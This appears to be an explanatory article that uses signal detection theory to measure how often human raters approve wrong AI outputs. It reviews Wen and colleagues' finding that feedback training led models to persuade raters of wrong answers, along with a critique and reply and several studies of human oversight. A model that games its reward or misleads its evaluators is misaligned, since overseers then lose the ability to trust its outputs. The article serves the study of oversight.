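# Measuring how often human raters approve wrong AI outputs: a signal detection approach

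## What does signal detection theory measure when a person checks an AI answer?

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions that people make on uncertain evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a defendant is guilty. People may make mistakes because the evidence separates the two kinds of case poorly, or because they are too ready to answer yes. A count of mistakes combines these two causes, but signal detection theory measures each one separately.

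People who check the output of language models face the same sort of decision. The rater reads an answer and either approves it as correct or rejects it. Raters approve some wrong answers, and the remedy depends on why. Those who can't spot the errors need more time, more expertise or better tools, while those who approve answers too readily may only need stricter instructions.

### How ratings become a training signal

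A rater's mistakes affect more than the answer being checked, because developers train language models on raters' judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first collect human evaluations of a set of outputs. They then train a reward model to imitate those evaluations, since hiring people to score every output during training would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The wider term "feedback training" covers any training whose target is a human judgment or an automatic stand-in for one.

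One output can therefore have three scores: its correctness, the verdict of an individual rater who is usually short of time, and the reward model's prediction of such verdicts. Training uses only the prediction. Earlier studies that Wen and colleagues cite found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on those approvals can learn to score such answers highly, and training then favours them whether or not they are right. When Wen and colleagues tested this, human raters approved wrong outputs more often after the model was trained. That rise alone is consistent with either of the two causes.

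### Four outcomes, two rates

Scoring a rater requires a gold label for each output. This is a verdict on the output's correctness from a source more reliable than the rater, such as a full suite of tests for a program, or the answer that several people agreed on after reading a long passage without a time limit. An item is one output together with its question. Suppose a rater judges 200 items, half of which are correct according to their gold labels.

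| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Output is wrong | 30 (false positives) | 70 (correct rejections) | 100 |

Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that a table like this has four cells but only two pieces of information, one per row. Once we know that the rater approved 80% of the correct outputs, we also know that they rejected the other 20%. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, here 0.80. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves, here 0.30. Psychologists usually call F the false-alarm rate.

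Neither rate means much without the other. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which people study 25 faces and then see only those 25 again. Someone who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score, but may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. Only a test that also includes new faces can distinguish the two.

The same problem can arise in studies of AI oversight. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Over four blocks of trials, the researchers lowered the system's accuracy from 90% to 0%, and the participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there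 were only two possible answers, the 42% of classifications that were wrong were exactly those that matched the AI's advice, which amounts to a false-positive rate of 0.42. But the block has no hit rate because it contained no correct recommendations, so readers cannot tell from the false-positive rate alone whether participants failed to notice the bad advice or were inclined to follow any advice.

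### Two curves and a cutoff

To infer the two causes from the two rates, the theory assumes that each output gives the rater an impression of how right it looks, on a scale from very doubtful to very convincing. Correct outputs look more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs look convincing and some correct ones look doubtful. A plot of how often each strength of impression occurs shows two overlapping bell curves, with the wrong outputs on the left and the correct ones on the right.

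The rater then needs a cutoff, approving outputs that look more convincing than the cutoff and rejecting the rest. H is the share of the area under the correct-output curve that lies to the right of the cutoff, and F is the same share for the wrong-output curve. A stricter cutoff lowers both rates and a more lenient one raises both, so H can rise while F falls only if the curves move farther apart.

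Nobody can observe this inner scale, but the two rates are enough to measure distances along it if both curves are normal (Gaussian) and equally wide. Real data often break the equal-width assumption, and the simple formulas then need amending. The z-transform converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For a normal curve, z(p) is how many standard deviations from the mean a point must be for a proportion p of the curve to lie below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets and statistics packages have this function built in.

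Take the rater in the table. If 80% of correct outputs lie above the cutoff, the centre of their curve must be z(0.80) = 0.842 standard deviations above it. If only 30% of wrong outputs lie above the cutoff, the centre of their curve must be 0.524 below it. Adding the two distances gives the gap between the curves, 1.37. This is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

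A d′ of zero means that H equals F, so the rater approves wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, whether that rate is high or low.

The other number, the criterion c, gives the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For this rater, c is −½(0.842 − 0.524), or −0.16, which puts the cutoff slightly to the left of the midpoint. Negative values mean leniency, a tendency to approve outputs whether they are right or wrong, and positive values mean strictness. At c = 0, the rater rejects correct outputs at the same rate as they approve wrong ones.

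The formulas fail for rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite z. Wixted recommends a small adjustment, which gives a rater who approved 25 correct outputs out of 25 a hit rate of 24.5/25, or 0.98. The adjustment is harmless when few raters need it, but it makes an adjusted rater's d′ depend on the number of items in the test. A rater who approved 100 out of 100 would get a hit rate of 0.995 instead of 0.98, and that difference alone adds about half a standard deviation to d′.

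### One false-positive rate, two explanations

Suppose that a developer trains the model further, the rater judges a new batch of outputs, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.47. This could have happened in two ways.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Pure leniency | 0.90 | 0.47 | 1.37 | −0.60 |
| Pure loss on wrong outputs | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.93 | −0.38 |

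(The new F is 0.466 before rounding, and d′ and c come from that figure.)

In the case of pure leniency, the cutoff moves left by 0.44 standard deviations and the curves stay in place. The rater approves more outputs, both correct and wrong, and d′ does not change. In the case of pure loss, the curve of wrong outputs moves right by the same amount because wrong outputs have become more convincing, while the cutoff and the curve of correct outputs stay in place. The two curves now overlap more, so d′ drops by about a third, though the rater still approves 80% of correct outputs.

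The false-positive rate rises by the same amount in both cases. The hit rate, which is how often raters approve correct outputs, rises by ten points when raters become more lenient but stays the same when they become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Readers therefore can't tell which change happened from a study that reports only how often raters approve wrong outputs.

A fall in c is poor evidence, on its own, that raters have lowered their standards. In the table, c falls from −0.16 to −0.38 under pure loss even though the cutoff has not moved. This happens because c measures the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint shifts when one of the curves does.

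A measured increase in leniency can come from a change in the outputs rather than in the rater. If training made all outputs, right and wrong, look more polished, both curves would shift to the right while the cutoff stayed in place. H and F would then rise exactly as they do when a rater becomes more lenient. The formulas give only the positions of the curves and the cutoff relative to one another, so they cannot distinguish the two cases.

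Percent correct can fall when a rater becomes more lenient, even if the rater separates right from wrong as well as before. With equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, the three cases give 75%, 72% and 67%, and leniency alone accounts for the drop from 75% to 72%. Wixted gives a starker example, in which one person has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, and another has rates of 0.98 and 0.50. They score 84% and 74%, yet d′ is about 2 for both. More broadly, he argues that every accuracy score implies a theory of how people decide, and that researchers who use percent correct to avoid theory usually haven't noticed the one they are assuming.

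Equal accuracy can also hide different kinds of error. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same formulas to language models that must decide whether a request calls for an outside tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. The Gemma model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the Phi model called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The Gemma model therefore needs to call the tool more often, and the Phi model less often.

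Dong and colleagues also show why one should be cautious about inferring a motive from the criterion. They reversed the wording of the questions so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". The other twelve showed reluctance under both wordings. For human raters, too, c would reflect any habit of clicking "correct", along with fatigue, politeness toward the software, or a considered view that rejecting good work is the worse mistake.

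### When the error is the signal

So far, the signal has been a correct output, and a hit has meant approving it. Studies of oversight often reverse this and treat the error as the signal, which changes the names of all four outcomes.

| What the rater does | Name if the correct output is the signal | Name if the error is the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a correct output | Hit | Correct rejection |
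| Rejects a correct output | Miss | False alarm |
| Approves a wrong output | False positive (false alarm) | Miss |
| Rejects a wrong output | Correct rejection | Hit |

When the error is the signal, the hit rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate is 1 − H. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ is still z(H) − z(F), but c becomes ½[z(H) + z(F)], reversing its sign. Our starting rater now has a hit rate of 0.70, a false-alarm rate of 0.20, a d′ of 1.37 and a c of +0.16. The rater is as lenient as before, because a positive c now means reluctance to report an error.

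*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a clear case of the reversed labelling, though its overseers are language models, not people. Five models judged 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended, for example, a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Each recommendation was either right or broke exactly one requirement, and the overseers could always see the evidence that exposed the error. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its choice, from no account at all to a long one that asserted careful checking. With long accounts, the overseers still rejected nearly every error, but they also rejected more of the good recommendations. In the most susceptible model, these false alarms rose from 58% to 96%.

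Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift toward a more negative c, which in their labelling means readier rejection. A reader used to the opposite convention would mistake it for growing leniency. In terms of approval, that model's hit rate fell from 0.42 to 0.04. The rise in false alarms is the firmer finding. It is harder to say whether the criterion alone moved, because when an overseer approves almost no errors, the z-value of that rate and the division between d′ and c both depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates.

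In some studies, the signal is a feature of the material being judged rather than the AI's answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. A hit meant accepting a theme that was present. People who received recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people who worked alone, but overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias because a comparison of accuracy would have missed it.

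Two qualifications apply when extending this result to the checking of AI answers. First, the model's baseline criterion was strict, at 1.16, so people given recommendations became less strict but not lenient. Second, the study's c measures readiness to accept a theme, whatever the AI advised. Accepting a theme against the AI's advice would therefore count toward leniency in the study, but would be a rejection of the AI's output under the definition of approval used above.

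### From faint sounds to AI oversight

Wixted traces the idea behind signal detection theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight varies from one lifting to the next because of noise in the nervous system. On that view, people misjudge which of two weights is heavier because the lighter one felt heavier that time, not because they guessed at random, and the frequency of such errors shows how far apart the two sensations are. Louis Thurstone extended the method in 1927 to things without a physical measure, such as preferences between brands. In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to judgments of one stimulus at a time, the kind of judgment a rater makes when checking a single output. Langholtz (2025) instead traces the theory to the interpretation of electronic signals in early radar, and says psychologists then applied the model to the perception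 of light and sound.

David Green and John Swets brought the theory together in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which work on AI oversight still cites. It was later applied to memory research and medical diagnosis, and then to people who work with machines. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the equal-variance model to predict how much responsibility a person bears when an automatic classifier helps with a decision. It gives the human and the machine separate d′ values and expresses the person's threshold as a likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be under "signal" than under "noise" before the person answers yes. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to the rater's in *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, where people in two online experiments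 validated information that an AI system had extracted.

Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, without much clarity on what makes it effective. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) argue that it depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they propose signal detection theory as a general framework for studying what helps or hinders detection. The error is the signal. Sensitivity is how well people can detect it, and response bias is their tendency to report an error for a given amount of perceived evidence. The paper gives examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either quantity.

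Errors here include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfairness, someone has to choose a standard before any judgment can count as a hit or a false alarm, and a rater who detects unfairness well by one standard may do badly by another. The same problem arises for any output whose correctness is open to argument, because d′ measures agreement with the gold label and is only as meaningful as that label.

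Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take up this proposal in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in. They ask whether the relevant cues are available and whether overseers notice them and interpret them correctly. Missing or unnoticed cues would bring the two curves closer together. The perceived downsides of intervening, which they also discuss, would more likely move the cutoff, as would productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

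This measurement has some practical importance because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists, which take little effort but may be satisfied by oversight that does not work, with experiments that observe whether overseers catch erroneous outputs and override them. Such an experiment would also have to include correct outputs and count how many the overseers reject, because otherwise an overseer who rejected everything would pass.

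## What happened to approval of wrong outputs in the main experiment?

Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's outputs from before and after feedback training, without telling them which were which. Before training, raters approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs, depending on the task and the reward. After training, they approved between 48% and 70%. No other experiment described here measures the effect so directly, but a later critique found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained their models.

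### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each question comes with four possible answers, and three to five people working without a time limit decided which was right. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model chose between them and wrote an argument for its choice.

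The programming task used APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on a known input and checks the result. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues started with two small models. For the reading task, they trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate about 2,100 reference solutions.

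### Three stand-ins for human approval

They then ran reinforcement learning with two rewards for the reading task and one for programming. The "task-specific" reward came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments, collected in an earlier study of AI debate. The "general" reward came from a model trained on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two models' responses to the same prompt.

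For programming there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues watched how their raters worked and designed a reward to imitate them. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often.

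This crude rule matched the raters' verdicts well, with a correlation of 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one rater and another (0.63). True correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49. The raters' approval therefore followed the easy tests more closely than it did the full test suite, so a model could gain approval without becoming more correct.

### The raters and their task

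Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After each person completed ten trial items, the researchers dropped those with very low accuracy, especially any who agreed blindly with the model's arguments, and kept 35. For programming they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten. They dropped those who had submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or had carelessly rejected programs because of malformed tests.

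Because of this screening, the false-positive rates in the reading task describe raters who had shown some willingness to disagree. An unscreened crowd would probably have approved more wrong outputs.

Raters in the reading task saw the passage, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passage alone would take about 15 minutes to read at ordinary speed, so they could only search it. Programming raters had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. No rater saw the same question twice.

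Every rater gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval and everything else as disapproval. An "unsure" answer of 50% therefore counts as disapproval, and a rater who moves from 50% to 75% raises the approval rate as much as one who moves from 0% to 100%.

Raters earned $3 for a reading judgment if it was correct and $1.50 otherwise. A programming judgment made at full confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one made at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" paid $2. These payments favour neither approval nor rejection, but they do favour confident answers. A programming rater who had no idea whether an output was correct would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against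 reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

### Which outputs the rates count

Each comparison used 250 questions. On 200 of them, the starting model and the trained model were either both right or both wrong, and Wen and colleagues balanced the two kinds. On the other 50, only one model was right. They reweighted the judgments to undo this selection and estimate approval, correctness and rater error for a typical batch of outputs.

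They computed the false-positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, which in this design is around 100 per comparison. This keeps the comparison fair, because a trained model might otherwise fail on a different and more deceptive set of questions. It also means that the rates apply only to questions hard enough that both models got them wrong, not to wrong outputs in general.

In the reading task, the restriction also holds the answer constant. Each question has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong have chosen the same one. The raters therefore saw the same passage, question and wrong answer, and only the argument differed. Wrong programs can differ in much more than presentation. In one pair that Wen and colleagues present, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the trained model's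 program passed every test its rater wrote.

### The rise in approval

| Training reward | False-positive rate, before → after | Raters' error rate, before → after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

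The abstract of the published paper reports that the false-positive rate rose by "24.1%" on QuALITY and "18.3%" on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were about 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward. With the general reward, the rate on QuALITY rose by 23.5 points.

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, so a developer who relied on these raters would have wrongly concluded that the outputs had improved.

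The raters' error rate is the share of all their verdicts that were wrong, including rejections of correct outputs. Before the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters in the reading task were wrong about two times in five. Afterward they were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random. Wen and colleagues report no hit rates, though one can estimate them from the other figures. The balanced sample also contained about 100 questions that the model got right both before and after training, so the researchers could have counted approvals of correct outputs in the same way as approvals of wrong ones.

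All three increases exceed the 95% margin of error, which a simple calculation puts at about 13 points either side if each wrong output received one judgment. The difference between 24.1 and 23.5 doesn't tell us much, because the same starting model had a false-positive rate of 41.0% in one reading comparison and 46.7% in the other. A gap of that size is unsurprising, since the two comparisons used different sets of questions.

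### Were the raters to blame?

To check whether a few unusually gullible raters had produced the result, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models' outputs. The rate was higher on the trained model's outputs for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests of whether the average change within a rater differs from zero gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049.

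The programming result is fragile because it is based on ten people and only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold. All three tests are also of the overall error rate, which can rise when raters reject more correct outputs. The tests therefore support the claim that judging became harder, but they do not directly test the rise in approval of wrong outputs.

Programming raters don't seem to have tried less hard with the trained model's outputs. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The evidence of equal effort is weaker in the reading task. People used the full three minutes for both models, so the time limit could have hidden any extra effort, and time spent doesn't measure how carefully they read.

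### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the gold labels, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer or passing every unit test. Raters then judged outputs for a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while overall approval rose slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had under the stand-in rewards.

This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning alone. The programming result is easier to interpret than the reading result, because raters became more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's arguments, which remained generally unconvincing. Many raters answered "unsure", which the study counts as disapproval. The false-positive rate can therefore stay low because the arguments are unconvincing, even if raters are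 no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

### Faults in the training setup

Earlier experiments on misleading models had usually prompted or trained them to mislead. Wen and colleagues presented their result as an accidental effect of a standard training process. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, dispute that description. They had set out to build on the experiment, and when they reran the released code for the reading task with the general reward, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original.

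They also noticed that their trained models settled on one letter, either "A" or "B", and gave it about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that even the starting model they released answered "B" to 88.5% of questions. If a model picks the same letter whatever the passage says, its arguments for right answers are no better informed than its arguments for wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the model received. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. It judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories had too little. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but when given the full stories,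 it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. They could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model usually could not work out the correct answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the main thing the language model could learn was how to persuade.

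Wen and colleagues took the improvement in the arm trained on true correctness as a sign that their training code worked, but that arm could not have revealed this second fault because it used gold labels instead of the reward models.

Programming was less affected. The code limited both the problem descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard for people to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in programming.

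### What changed after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B to handle the longer inputs. They also had the language model reason before answering, instead of answering first and explaining afterwards as in the original. Finally, they told the reward model which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

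That is a large difference, but several things changed at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story matters for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text. The choice of model or the new prompts must have played some part, but the team did not test those two changes separately.

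Their test for reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage) is also narrower than the concern that Wen and colleagues raised, because it requires accuracy to fall. The test would not flag a model whose arguments grow more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat, although raters would approve more of its outputs for no good reason.

Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They showed that the repaired model is wrong less often, but the false-positive rate is calculated only from the outputs that are still wrong. Those might be as convincing as before, or more so, and nobody has asked raters to judge them. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, so they expect the effects in the original study to be considerably inflated. That inference is reasonable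 but untested. Computing time was one obstacle to doing more, since each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they object that this experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments in the ordinary way.

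### The reply

Chandna and colleagues printed a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They write that the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design, because the experiment was a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case for studying a problem. They did not prompt the model to deceive or explicitly reward it for deception, and they say that a process is not intentionally misleading just because its reward can be exploited. They concede that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about how much makes a process intentionally misleading.

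The researchers defend the realism of their setup by pointing out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article.

The second argument fits the experiment poorly. The raters had only three minutes with the passage, but that was enough to look up a quotation, and the reward model had no passage. The judges in the debate study that supplied the human verdicts also lacked the full story, but they had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The reply does not explain why the code used 482 tokens when the model could take 4,096. The original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing passage, and its readers would have taken "a standard RLHF pipeline" to mean something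 else.

Raters approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs under blind conditions, and the critique gives no reason to doubt that count. But it weakens the case that ordinary feedback training would have the same effect, more so for reading than for programming.

### Checking answers of varying difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) published a larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, in *Nature* in the same month as the first version of Wen and colleagues' paper. It compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, some raw and others "shaped up" by instruction training or human feedback. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. In one of the two human studies, participants saw a model's output and either marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not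 really answering) or said they were unsure.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe range of difficulty, where the model rarely makes mistakes and people catch the ones it makes. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On other questions, participants often accepted wrong answers. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to the hard ones, even though the models got those wrong more often.

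The study also suggests that training can increase wrong approvals without making any given error more persuasive. Raw models often produced text that did not answer the question. Shaped-up models did this far less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Raters can easily reject non-answers, so if a study counts them as wrong outputs, its false-positive rate will rise as they become rarer.

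Zhou and colleagues plot people's errors against difficulty. They do not compare approval of one model's wrong outputs before and after training, so their human results are not a second measurement of the effect that Wen and colleagues reported. Most participants were not experts, and the models predate those that reason at length or use outside tools.

### Human studies with newer models

More recent work confirms that people approve many wrong answers, but the experiments mostly vary what raters see alongside the answer. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates because they could follow an explanation but probably could not solve the problems, which came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged four correct and four wrong answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.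 There were five groups of 25 people. The study reports approval of both correct and wrong answers, so the formulas for d′ and c apply directly.

| What came with the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
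| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In every group, people approved roughly half of the wrong answers. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the differences in F between groups could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the full reasoning approved many more correct answers than those who saw none, and practically the same share of wrong ones, so their d′ was at least as high as with the two-sided explanation. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation really helps them tell right from wrong.

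Other studies report similar levels of misplaced trust, with less detail about its source. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions chosen because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The result may not apply to mistakes the model makes with more confidence.

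*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full text, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, and a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. People worked faster with the retrieval tool than with the full text, at about the same quality. The explanation also made them faster, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, particularly when the answers were long.

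The highest figure comes from *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a small study of students and digital-circuit problems. In 68% of judgments on seven questions, students marked an incorrect response from GPT, Claude or Gemini as correct. None of the models had matched the official solutions to those questions, so there is no hit rate to compare with the 68%. The students were also asked which model had produced the correct answer, and this question could encourage them to pick one even when all were wrong.

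Only *RLHS* (2025) varies the training. Its human study assigned each person a shopping assistant trained either on immediate feedback or on feedback given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Participants rated their satisfaction, learned what they had actually bought and then chose whether to keep it. This design could show whether a model had pleased people by misleading them, but it records satisfaction and regret rather than whether people approve or reject answers with gold labels.

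## Is the share of wrong outputs approved the same as the share of approved outputs that are wrong?

The rater in the first worked example approved 80 of the 100 correct outputs and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 30%. Someone who receives only the 110 approved outputs gets 30 wrong ones, so the false-discovery rate is 30/110, or 27%.

The two rates were close only because that test had equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs. The false-discovery rate changes with how often the model is right, while the false-positive rate stays the same if raters judge each output the same way whatever the mix of correct and wrong ones. Raters may judge differently when errors become rare.

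### From one rate to the other

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct. Raters approve a share H of these, so correct approvals make up pH of all outputs. Wrong outputs make up 1 − p of the total and raters approve a share F of them, so wrong approvals make up (1 − p)F. Dividing the wrong approvals by all approvals gives the false-discovery rate, which is an application of Bayes' rule:

false-discovery rate = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

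Suppose a rater with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 judges 1,000 outputs from each of three models.

| Share of outputs correct | Correct outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 270 | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 810 | 30 | 30% | 3.6% |

The rater is equally good in all three rows, approving correct outputs three times as often as wrong ones. An approval therefore cuts the odds that an output is wrong to a third. With the weakest model, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so most approved outputs are still wrong. With the strongest model, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27.

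The two rates are equal only when the number of approved outputs equals the number of wrong outputs. For this rater, that happens when about 44% of outputs are correct.

Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, describes a screening test that detects 80% of people with mild cognitive impairment and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. About 1% of the population has the condition. Among 10,000 people tested, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 495, so 86% of the positive results are false even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. By contrast, a good language model's outputs are usually correct, so the false-discovery rate is well below the false-positive rate and can make careless checking look safe.

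### When the two measures move in opposite directions

Suppose a developer improves a model so that 90% of its outputs are correct instead of 60%. The remaining errors are harder to spot, so the false-positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.50, while the hit rate stays at 0.90.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs correct | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.28 |
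| Wrong outputs approved, per 1,000 outputs | 120 of 400 | 50 of 100 |
| False-discovery rate | 18% | 6% |
| Rater's accuracy | 82% | 86% |
| Raw approval | 66% | 86% |

The false-discovery rate falls by two-thirds while the false-positive rate rises by two-thirds. Users are better off, since an approved output is now much less likely to be wrong. But the rater has become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and now catches only half of the model's mistakes. Reporting only one of these rates would make the change look like a clear success or a clear failure.

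When a developer moves a model to harder questions, the false-positive rate can fall while the false-discovery rate rises. If correctness falls from 90% to 50% and the false-positive rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the false-discovery rate rises from 3.6% to 18%. It rises because the model produces many more wrong outputs, even though raters reject a larger share of them.

### Accuracy, error rate and raw approval

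The rater's accuracy went up in the first case even though their discrimination got worse. Accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), the average of the rater's accuracy on correct outputs and on wrong ones, weighted by how common each kind is. It rose because this rater was always better with correct outputs, and the improved model produced more of them. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored 60% before and 90% after, more than the real rater's 86%.

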